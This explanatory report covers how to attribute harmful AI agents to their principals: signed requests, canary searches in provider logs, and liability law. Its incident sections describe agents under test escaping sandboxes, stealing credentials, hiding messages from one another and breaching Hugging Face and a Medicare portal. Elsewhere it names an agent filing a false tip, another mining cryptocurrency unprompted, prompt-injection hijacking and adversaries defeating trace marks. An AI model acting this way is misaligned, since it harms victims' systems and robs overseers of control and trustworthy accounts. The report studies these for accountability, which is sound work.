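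A ban would therefore mainly block agents that admit to being agents. Few legitimate agents carry verified identification, so a shop would turn away nearly all the honest ones it recognised. The co-founder of a pillow company told Digiday's *Marketers face dilemma around rising bot and AI web traffic* that blocking every non-human agent "would cost us more than it saves", because AI assistants sent it customers who were unusually likely to buy. Developers of honest agents could also respond by making them look more like browsers. Traffic from agents that use browsers already rose from 12.5 million requests in August to 58.2 million in September on the websites DataDome monitors, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

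Narrower rules are more practical. A service can refuse any visitor that claims a known agent's name but fails verification, which has little effect on honest agents as long as the service keeps its lists of keys and addresses current. Fastly recommends blocking such visitors when they request private files. A service can also require stronger proof of identity from both people and agents before a payment or a change of payee. In Cequence's October sample, 85% of agent visits only read pages or compared products, so these checks would not affect most of them. But the checks verify the customer, so a hijacked agent working in a properly verified session could still get through.

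Even a perfect ban on unsigned requests would increase demand for stolen keys and straw principals, because offenders who now send such requests would need somebody else's signature. Investigators would have a name to follow in more cases, but a larger share of those names would be wrong.

### Why errors matter more as penalties rise

Suppose investigators trace 1,000 signed frauds in a year and always fine the principal named in the record £500. If the named principal is guilty in 900 cases and a thief or hijacker is responsible for the other 100, innocent people pay £50,000 in total.

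Suppose the penalty then rises to £30,000, which deters 800 of the 900 guilty principals. The thieves and hijackers carry on, because somebody else pays the penalty. Investigators now trace 200 frauds and punish the wrong person in half of them, so innocent people pay £3 million. The number of errors hasn't changed, but the share of punishments that fall on innocent people has risen from 10% to 50%. These figures are invented, and real investigators would clear some of the innocent. The share would be even higher if the new penalty persuaded some of the 800 to buy a stolen key instead of giving up fraud.

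Heavy penalties for the named principal also give honest people a reason not to sign. If Ms Rao could lose £30,000 because someone copied a key from her laptop, she might prefer an agent with no key registered to her. The standard of proof therefore needs to rise with the penalty. A valid signature may be enough for a shop to cancel an order, but it is a poor basis for a large fine if nobody has asked who else could have signed.

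### How an accused principal could rebut a signed record

Suppose the linen shop holds a valid order for twenty sheets, signed with a key registered to Ms Rao, and she says she never placed it. Her denial alone is weak evidence, because a guilty principal would say the same.

If an accused owner thinks someone stole her key, the most useful evidence, when it exists, is a dated trace of the theft from before the order. Of the 2,622 leaked keys with valid certificates that Ferry and colleagues found, 1,888 came from GitHub, which records when each key first appeared. A malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2.0 left similar evidence by posting stolen credentials to GitHub, and GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 compromised machines. Ferry and colleagues also propose public logs of compromised keys so that issuers can reject them. If those logs recorded dates, an accused owner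 could use them too.

A leak shows only that someone else could have signed. A dishonest principal could publish a key on purpose before a fraud and then point to the leak. Ms Rao would also need evidence about the order, such as a log showing that her agent was idle, or a delivery address and a sending computer unconnected to her. If the sheets went to a stranger, the delivery address may help her more than any cryptographic evidence. If a thief copied the key from her laptop without posting it anywhere, she may have no dated record of the theft.

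To check a claim of hijacking, investigators need different records: the instructions she gave, everything the agent read before the order, and the steps it took afterwards. The hostile page may have changed since then, so a saved copy is more useful than its address. Running the agent again on the saved page is a weak test. If the text hijacks the agent 10% of the time, the agent will behave normally in all ten of ten reruns about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so ten normal runs don't disprove her story. A successful hijack doesn't fully prove it, because she could have written the page herself. Investigators would have to find out who controlled the page and who gained from the order.

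An individual rarely holds any of this. If Ms Rao uses Errand's assistant, Errand keeps the logs, and if the thief got in through Errand's own systems, the company has a reason to blame her. If an outside party held a copy of the log's latest hash, Errand could not rewrite the entries unnoticed, but it could still delete them. If Errand deletes its logs after 30 days and the shop complains after six months, the signed order could be the only record left.

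## Tracing agents that carry no identifier

Most agents sign nothing and appear in no registry, so an investigator usually has to work from traces an agent left by accident. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, people connected an unlabelled agent to the company or account behind it, mostly with evidence the victims did not have.

### Two investigations of one break-in

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its servers after its alarm system, which uses AI models to sort security alerts, linked several suspicious signals. Investigators used AI agents to analyze a log of the intruder's more than 17,000 actions, and within hours they had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was a system of AI agents that worked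 through a swarm of short-lived computing environments and kept its instructions on public services. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July. It still did not know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a provider's model or on one the attacker had downloaded.

Tracing the traffic back could have led to the wrong people. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. They also took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and worked from there, so an address in Hugging Face's log might belong to a bystander.

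OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had exposed its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside storage account.

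On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators had seen the intruder take them. Its evidence also included the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately, and they discovered this 11 days after the first actions in the recovered logs.

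OpenAI could have known much earlier that its models were escaping their test environments. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal server, and OpenAI cancelled the credentials the agents had stolen, fixed the flaw and deleted the messages they had been leaving for one another. Testing continued, and four days later the agents found another way to communicate.

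An identifier would have shortened the search only if it had stayed attached to the traffic. OpenAI could have signed every request that left its test environment, but the agents were not supposed to reach the internet. They got out by making an internal server fetch data for them, then passed requests through other people's accounts, so a signature added at the official exit would probably have been missing from the requests that reached Hugging Face.

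The server's name served as an identifier, though nobody had designed it to. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name, but if it had done so by 17 July and mentioned the name when OpenAI called, OpenAI might have recognised its own server three days sooner. A habit of exchanging such clues quickly might therefore have helped more in this case than a signing scheme.

### What California has been able to find out

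On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the attack, so nobody needed to trace it further, but state officials still needed the company's records. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, including material on the outside accounts its agents had used. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California followed in September.

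California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The state says this amounts to a public nuisance and unfair competition. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from these practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

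Part of California's complaint against OpenAI concerns evidence that only OpenAI holds. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California says it does not know the full scope because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

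OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Even so, an attorney general with subpoena powers and a known suspect has had to ask the public for information (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A small business trying to trace a refund fraud would have much less leverage over a model provider.

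### A breach that the victim did not notice

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that government systems failed to detect the breach, and that Australia's investigation would examine why.

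OpenAI discovered it by searching its own records. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed billions of past test and training runs for other organisations its agents might have affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
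| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Finding the incident took almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then took another four to tell the victim. Services Australia also depended on OpenAI for an account of what the agent had done, and that account changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In both, OpenAI said it had found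 no evidence of access to patient records.

A signature on the agent's requests would probably not have helped on 19 June, since nobody at Services Australia was looking for an intruder. But once OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, any organisation could have searched its logs for requests signed by OpenAI, and Services Australia might have found the breach seven weeks before the email arrived. Signatures would work less well for traffic that passes through somebody else's system. At one of the other three Australian agencies involved, OpenAI's agents fetched statistics through outside browsing and download services.

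### A false tip and an espionage campaign

Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. An identifier would have been easy to include and would have let the police ask Anthropic about the tip before spending time on it. But the police could not sensibly require identifiers, because witnesses who fear reprisals need to send tips anonymously, and a form that accepts anonymous tips from witnesses will also accept them from agents.

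In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which a group it suspected of having Chinese state backing used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. Identifiers would have been of little use, because the spies would have had no reason to sign their requests. Each target could see at most the intrusion into its own systems, but the model requests behind all the intrusions went through Anthropic, which could connect them.

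Even with its records, Anthropic could still only suspect who was responsible. An account with a model provider can be in a false name, and a government that sponsored the spying is unlikely to help identify the spies. A provider may also hold only part of the evidence. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to break into several Mexican government bodies, so neither company's logs alone would have contained the whole operation.

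### Putting a searchable mark in front of the agent

Providers' logs are often the best evidence of who is behind an unlabelled agent, but a victim cannot easily tell a provider what to look for. Even if the linen shop knew which provider to ask, that provider could not search millions of sessions for one described only as dishonest. To give the provider something specific to search for, Chocron and colleagues propose placing distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it.

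Suppose one of the sixty claimants is still exchanging messages with the shop's support desk. The search would go as follows:

1. The shop reports the suspected fraud to a body that providers have agreed to deal with, such as a police unit.
2. That body drafts the shop's next reply and includes a reference code that appears nowhere else.
3. The agent reads the reply and passes the text to its model, so the code ends up in the provider's log.
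4. The police unit notes when the agent received the reply and sends the code and a short time window to each participating provider.
5. Each provider searches only the sessions that were active in that window. It returns any match, and can suspend the account or hand over the customer's details through the proper legal process.

The victim doesn't need to know which provider the agent uses, and the agent's principal doesn't have to register or sign anything. The search runs inside the provider, so the police don't see other customers' sessions.

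Investigators can reach some agents directly, by replying to a message or calling a phone line that an agent answers. If they can't contact an agent, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there. This is easy for a scraper that returns to the same page every morning, but an agent that picks its victims unpredictably may never come across the canary. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone.

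Investigators may not always need to plant anything, since Chocron and colleagues also count any sufficiently long text that the agent read, provided it is unique within the time window. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intruding agents' actions, so it might have been able to send every provider an unusual line from a file they had opened, together with the time. That would have found OpenAI's agents only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

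A mark placed in what an agent reads ends up in the log of one session, which the provider can match to an account. A watermark on the agent's output, like the one on the linen company's photograph, would at best identify the model, and a popular model may have millions of users.

### Results in three settings

In the researchers' tests, a search for exact codes found every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in the cybersecurity exercises. The method's weakness was that codes did not always reach the model. Honest agents often summarise a web page or strip out its formatting first, and speech recognition can mishear a code on a phone call. Codes in visible text survived better than codes in hidden parts of a page. Even when a language model extracted the page's content, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

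A principal who wants to avoid being traced is harder to identify, so Chocron and colleagues also tested marks made up of traits of the content itself. For example, the shop's reply might come from a clerk who sounds impatient, mentions a holiday and ends every message with a question. Each trait is common, but few sessions in a given five minutes will show a particular combination. The investigators list possible traits, pick a few at random and keep the choice secret. A list of 30 traits gives 142,506 ways to choose five. The provider runs a classifier, a small program trained to recognise the traits, over each session and reports the sessions that show enough of the chosen traits.

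The three settings differed in what the agent read:

- **Web pages.** The researchers marked pages from a sample of 10,000 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and measured false matches on about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- **Conversations.** A language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn conversations on everyday topics. The researchers rewrote some of the human side to add the chosen traits and used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure false matches.
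- **Cyber tasks.** An agent tried to break into fifteen purpose-built websites, and the researchers marked the pages it read. They measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one mistake moves the rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

With five planted properties per session, the search gave these results:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found against an informed adversary |
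|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The informed adversary knew the full list of possible properties but not which five the investigators had chosen. In conversations, it still defeated the search about four times in five. This is a serious weakness because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation, and the principals most worth tracing are the most likely to study the method.

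With nine properties planted per conversation instead of five, the search found 84.7% of marked conversations against the same kind of adversary, up from 19.2%. Trying to evade the search also made the adversary's agent lose 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages it received. Losses like these would make a scammer's agent less effective, because it would get victims' names and bank details wrong. Chocron and colleagues measured these losses with nine properties, so their results do not show how much the agent lost with five.

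The results for honest conditions may also overstate how well the method works. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to use. The researchers say they did not run a comparison with matched lengths. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody has reported a trial on a provider's real logs, where sessions are far more varied.

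### Why most matches can be innocent

A search with a low error rate can still produce a list made up almost entirely of innocent people, because it checks thousands of innocent sessions to find one guilty one. Suppose 10,000 innocent conversations and the linen fraudster's are active at a provider during the search window. At the setting in the table, the search would wrongly flag 1.5% of the innocent conversations, or about 150, and very probably flag the fraudster's too.

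The provider can make the test stricter by requiring at least six of nine planted properties for a match. In the researchers' tests, this lowered the false-match rate to 0.20%, and the search found 79.0% of marked conversations. The search would then flag about 20 innocent conversations. Each flagged conversation would have a less than 4% chance of being the fraudster's (0.79 ÷ 20.79), and there would be a 21% chance that the fraudster was not on the list.

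The number of sessions active in the time window matters as much as the error rate. If the provider had a million active sessions instead of 10,000, the strict setting would wrongly flag 2,000 of them. Knowing the time of reading to within a minute instead of an hour could therefore help more than a better classifier. For web pages at the setting in the table, even 10,000 sessions would produce about 1,060 false matches, which is too many to be useful without other evidence.

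Investigators could also repeat the test while the agent is still talking, planting a new random set of properties in each of three separate exchanges and counting only sessions that match at least twice. If the errors are independent, this raises the chance of catching the fraudster to about 89% and cuts the expected number of innocent sessions on the list from 20 to about 0.12. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a long, rambling conversation that happens to show many of the properties once will probably do so again. Repetition should still help a great deal, though it requires a longer exchange with a suspected criminal.

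Manual review might be faster. Only one of the 21 flagged sessions is likely to contain a complaint about torn bed linen, so an employee of the provider could probably find it in a few minutes. But the employee would have to read some of the private conversations of 20 people who had done nothing wrong, and the review would work only if the crime were visible in the session.

If the fraudster is not a customer of the provider, the search would still flag about 20 conversations, all of them innocent. If the police asked five providers of the same size, they would get about 100 innocent matches and at most one correct one. Searching for an exact code largely avoids this problem, since an innocent session is very unlikely to contain a fresh random code, but it is less reliable against a principal who expects the search.

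Chocron and colleagues treat the output as a ranked list of candidates for an abuse team to review, and say providers should choose thresholds that suit the consequences of a false match. A match might justify a closer look at an account, but by itself it would be poor grounds for suspending the account and much worse grounds for a prosecution.

### What a log search cannot reach

The method depends on an honest provider that keeps logs linking each session's text to an account. Chocron and colleagues exclude dishonest providers from its scope. A provider that deletes its logs after a week cannot help trace a fraud discovered after a month. Searching for properties also requires data that the researchers expect providers to keep only briefly, so the request would have to arrive quickly. In the Medicare case, the victim first read of the intrusion 84 days after it happened.

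Cooperation is least certain when the agent belongs to the provider itself. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held the logs and was also responsible for the attack. It came forward, and its review found the Medicare breach that the Australian government had missed. But it chose when to tell the victim, and California is now in court with it partly over how much it has disclosed. Giving an outside body the right to search the logs would reduce this dependence on the provider, but the logs would still need to be complete.

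Agents whose models run on their principals' own machines can't be traced this way, because no provider sees the text. Chocron and colleagues argue that many agents can still be found, because the strongest models are available mainly through providers and recent attackers have used them. But when Hugging Face's investigators submitted the intruder's commands to hosted models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on their own computers, and it handled more than 17,000 events. If a downloadable model can do that kind of security work, some attackers will find one good enough too, and those blocked by hosted models' safeguards have a particular reason to switch.

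A government could also use the search to identify people whose agents read a website that criticises it. It could place a distinctive sentence on the site, then ask providers which accounts had agents that read the page. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and record them for audit. But their list of possible requesters includes platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies as well as the police. Unlike a registry, the method doesn't require people to identify themselves in advance, but it makes everyone who uses a hosted model searchable afterwards.

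A correct match still identifies only an account. That account may belong to someone whose API key was stolen, or to a company like Errand, in which case investigators would also need the company's logs. The provider may hold payment details, network addresses and the dates of earlier sessions, which give the police ordinary leads. In the linen case, the police could compare the account's payment card with the bank accounts that received the sixty refunds.

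## Legal liability once the principal is known

If the police search the provider's logs, compare the payment records and give the linen shop the principal's name, the shop has someone to sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the designers of China's national system, argues that the shop would otherwise have no legal remedy. Even a complete record of an anonymous fraud would leave it with nobody to take to court, and a bad reputation would warn other shops without compensating this one. The paper concludes that victims of fraud, injury and broken contracts need a reliable way to trace the harmful act to a definite legal person.

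They add that the person identified may not be the one responsible, because some of those named will be straw principals. Even someone who did set the agent to work may not be responsible for what it did, because an agent can do things its principal never asked for.

Suppose the shop holds a false refund claim with a generated photograph of a torn sheet, and nobody disputes that Ms Rao's agent sent it. At least three stories fit that evidence:

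1. She told the agent to claim refunds on undamaged sheets.
2. She told it to cut her household spending, and it chose a false claim as a way of doing so.
3. She asked it to compare linen shops, and text planted on a web page made it file the claim and send the money to a stranger.

The shop or a prosecutor has four main routes to liability, three against Ms Rao and one against the companies that built her agent:

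| Route | What the other side must show | She ordered the fraud | The agent chose it | An outsider hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | She meant to deceive the shop | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Negligence | She was careless, and the harm was foreseeable | Liable | Depends on what she could foresee | Depends on what she could foresee |
| Employer's liability | A worker did wrong in the course of the job | Liable anyway for her own order | Probably liable, if courts extend the rule to AI | Open to argument |
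| Product liability | The agent was defective when its developer released it | Developer probably not liable | Developer possibly liable | Developer possibly liable |

### Intent and the gap in criminal law

Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. In the first story Ms Rao has the guilty mind, and it does not help her that the agent wrote the claim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026), which deals mainly with UK law, cites an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. The wife, who knew nothing of the poison, was what lawyers call an innocent agent. An AI agent is even less of an obstacle to convicting the person behind it, because legally the agent has no mind.

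The second story leaves a gap in liability, because there may be no one who both committed the act and had the intent. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through the freelance site Fiverr to register the company and organise its meetings. The user never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may have thought the business was legitimate. Real agents have also broken rules unprompted. Krook mentions one from Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during training, although its task did not call for it.

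Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear guilt in only one of the twenty cases, that of a user who orders a crime. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the twenty cases concern the agent itself, which no court could convict under present law, and a prosecutor needs only one guilty person. But when an agent chooses a crime on its own, there may be no guilty person to prosecute.

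A dishonest principal could exploit this by giving vague orders. If Ms Rao told her agent to get her money back and never asked how, even her original instruction might not show that she meant to deceive anyone. A prosecutor would want any later messages in which the agent told her what it was doing. Deliberately avoiding the truth may not protect her. Krook notes that wilful ignorance can count as a guilty mind for people an agent hires, and a court might apply the same reasoning to the person who instructed the agent.

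Under English law, a person who helps with a crime is guilty only if they knew at least its essential facts. A student who passed a face check for money and lent a fraudster their name would be guilty of helping with the fraud only if the prosecution could show that they knew what the agents were for. The student could easily be the only person investigators can find, and Krook warns that the police may then have a strong incentive to hold them responsible.

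Krook proposes several ways to narrow the gap. One borrows from Australian law, in which a company's systems, policies and practices can show its state of mind even if no single employee intended a wrong. A developer could then be reckless as a company if it released agents without proper testing. Another adapts the UK's Animals Act 1971 to make the keeper of an agent with known dangerous tendencies liable for the harm it did, whatever the keeper intended. Krook concedes that this would not help when an agent had never misbehaved before. A third would make it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards. This would cover some of the people who give criminal orders, but it could also cover researchers who test those safeguards.

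### Negligence

The shop may not need to prove a crime to recover its money. In a UK negligence claim, it must show that Ms Rao owed it a duty of care, that she fell short of that duty, and that this caused it harm and loss. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is the main difficulty with agents. According to Krook, a user can foresee the ordinary steps of a task, such as opening an email program to send an email, but not necessarily the hundreds of other decisions an agent may make while doing it.

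People will be able to foresee more harms as they learn about agents' faults. Few people could have predicted prompt injection when agents were new, but anyone who now lets an agent read unfamiliar websites and spend money has less excuse. The choice of agent may matter too. PromptArmor found some models far easier to hijack than others, and someone who knowingly gave one of the most vulnerable models access to a bank account would have trouble arguing that a hijacking was unforeseeable.

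One contested test of carelessness compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent on average. In an invented example, one order in 1,000 goes wrong and the usual loss is £900, so the average loss is 90p an order. If Ms Rao could prevent it by spending 5p worth of her time glancing at each order before the agent sends it, by this test she was careless not to. If only one order in 100,000 goes wrong, the average loss is 0.9p and she can reasonably skip the check.

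Real jurors seem to reason differently. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cites research in which people deciding whether someone was negligent gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. If most people let their agents shop unsupervised, a jury might well excuse Ms Rao for doing so even where a cost-benefit test would find her negligent.

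### Employer's liability applied to AI

Under respondeat superior, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. This would help the shop, which would not have to prove that Ms Rao was careless or could have foreseen the fraud.

*How to Count AIs* describes the rule's limits under US agency law. Employers are generally not liable for a worker's independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of theirs. For example, a California court held that a hospital was not liable under this rule for an employee's sexual assault. Employers can still be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising the worker.

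In the second story the false claim served Ms Rao's purpose by cutting her spending, so the rule would probably apply to her. The third story is harder because the money went to a stranger, which suggests that the agent was no longer acting for her. But the agent may have treated the planted text as part of its job, as a clerk might act on a forged memo from the boss. A court could reasonably accept either reading, and its choice would decide who pays for most hijackings.

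The shop would also have to show that the agent did something wrongful, which brings back the problem of intent. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, and it is unclear whether an agent can know anything in the legal sense. Lawfare describes two approaches that participants discussed. One looks for the mental state that the subject actually experiences, while the other attributes whatever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. Participants split evenly over which approach suits humans, but most preferred some version of the second for AI. On that approach the agent meant to deceive, because it is hard to explain otherwise why it generated a picture of damage that it had no evidence of.

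If the wrong is carelessness, a court needs a standard for how careful an agent must be. Under one proposal, an agent would be unreasonable if it caused injuries at a higher rate than all actors, human and AI, combined in the same kind of work. Suppose people make 50 harmful mistakes in 10,000 mailings and agents make 30 in another 10,000. The combined rate is 0.4%, so an agent with a rate of 0.6% would fail the test. As safer agents took over more of the work, the combined rate would fall and the standard would become stricter. The test also requires reliable records of which agents caused which injuries.

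Even if courts accept the analogy, they may hesitate to make Ms Rao pay in full for a fraud she would have forbidden. The proceedings give this as one reason to want agents that refuse to break the law.

### Claims against the developer

The shop might prefer to sue a company with more money than Ms Rao. Product liability makes companies responsible for defects in what they sell, which here could mean Errand for the assistant and another developer for the model inside it. Krook explains that a US claimant must show that nobody substantially altered the product after it reached the market, and compares bypassing a model's safeguards to altering a product. If Ms Rao tricked an agent built to refuse fraud, the developer would have a good defence.

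The developer could also argue that her interference broke the chain of causation between its product and the harm. Krook thinks a developer relying on this defence should have to prove who the user was and that the user bypassed the safeguards, and perhaps also that the safeguards were adequate. If courts agreed, a developer that did not know its customers would lose the defence. That would give developers a reason to keep identity records even if no law required them.

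The shop has a stronger case in the second and third stories, because nobody interfered with the safeguards. It could argue that an agent which invents evidence to please its user, or obeys any web page it reads, was defective from the start. It would help the shop to show that a rival product resists such attacks much more often. The developer would probably reply that it tested the agent as carefully as its competitors test theirs. In UK negligence law, following a practice that responsible professionals accept is a defence if the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. Industry standards for testing agents could therefore protect developers as well as the public.

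### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section comes from the bill AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

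The change does not make anyone liable who would not have been liable before, since the person suing must still prove negligence or some other wrong. It applies to lawsuits, not prosecutions, so the criminal-law gap remains. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They can also point to the fault of other people, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

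In the second story, Ms Rao could not argue in a Californian court that the agent acted by itself, but she could argue that she had no reason to expect a fraud. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish these two similar arguments. In the third story, she could blame whoever planted the text. If the court divided the fault between them and nobody could find the culprit, the shop might recover only her share of the loss.

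The ban matters more when the defendant knew a lot about its agents. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July break-in, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had acted on their own initiative. It could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but it would have to explain why testing continued after it discovered on 4 July that the agents had stolen credentials.

### The dispute over liability and insurance

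At the Cambridge workshop, some scholars thought that adapting existing rules would give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Lawfare reports that they looked mainly to respondeat superior and related rules that make companies liable for crimes and other wrongs. Market pressure and existing law would constrain companies even without new regulation.

Others doubted that liability would improve behaviour, because companies that develop and use AI already insure themselves against claims by outsiders. The insurer pays those claims, so the company may have little reason to be careful. Liability then improves behaviour only if the insurer charges riskier customers more or helps them reduce their risks.

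Suppose Errand expects to pay £1,600 a year in claims, and a £500 safeguard would halve that. Without insurance, Errand would spend £500 to save £800. With insurance at a flat price, the safeguard would save it nothing, so Errand would not buy it. If the insurer can check for the safeguard and cut the premium by £800, the safeguard is worth buying again. The doubters argue that insurers often cannot check for safeguards and price them in this way. They cited cybersecurity, where insurance does not seem to have led companies to protect themselves better.

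Cybersecurity is a fair comparison, since insurers there also have to judge software they can't easily inspect and attackers who keep changing their methods, but it doesn't settle the matter. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, and the proceedings leave open whether they will collect enough data to price these policies well. Better attribution might help, because an insurer that could see which agents, with which safeguards, had caused which claims would know more about its customers than cyber insurers usually do.

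The disagreement concerned private companies. Few participants disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

### Telling one agent from another

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that knowing which human an agent works for may not be enough to prevent harm. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart. They illustrate the need for both with their story of the network intrusion, set in 2030.

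In a hypothetical case, a man taps "yes" when the Claude app on his phone offers to speed up his internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a network service built on GPT-7 and sends small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. The connection improves. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime. The Qwen agents no longer exist, every other system involved reports that it stayed within its instructions, and nobody acknowledges the agent that approved the connection as theirs.

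Thin identity would let the FBI identify the people behind each of these agents. It might find that one of them set a trap or was careless. But if everyone behaved reasonably, punishing the man who tapped "yes" would prevent nothing, because he could not have watched every step, and if he had to, he would have had no reason to use an agent.

The authors compare this to a supermarket employee who murders people. If the law could punish only the supermarket, the employee, who is best placed to prevent the murders, would have no legal reason to hold back. They think agents' incentives matter for the same reason. An agent pursues goals and adjusts its plans to costs, so the prospect of losing money it needs should change what it does, whether or not it feels anything.

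A penalty deters only if it falls on the right agent. The paper gives the example of twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other carries on. It is often unclear which situation applies to AI agents. Seventeen copies of Claude might share one goal, or each might care only about finishing its own task.

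Krook considers punishing agents impractical because if a platform punishes one session, the user can open another, and if it punishes a whole model, it also penalizes millions of sessions that did nothing wrong.

### Companies that AI agents run

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A public registry would record its owners, which would provide thin identity.

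The owner would give a secret key to a managing agent, which could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to £100. Anything an agent did with a valid key or permission would count as the company's act. The company could not avoid liability by claiming that a junior agent had gone beyond its job, as an employer sometimes can with a human employee.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and a court can take both from an A-corp that breaks the law. A managing agent would therefore share its key only with agents it trusted to share its goals. If it chose badly, the others would waste the company's resources and the company would fail. Over time, the authors argue, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and nobody would have to decide how many AIs were inside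 it.

Whether legal penalties deter agents depends largely on whether the agents care about a company's future. An agent that exists for one job may lose nothing when a fine arrives a year later. The authors have built an online simulation of how language models respond to legal penalties, but they report no results from it. They also argue that badly run companies will fail, but this happens only gradually, and each failing company may leave victims.

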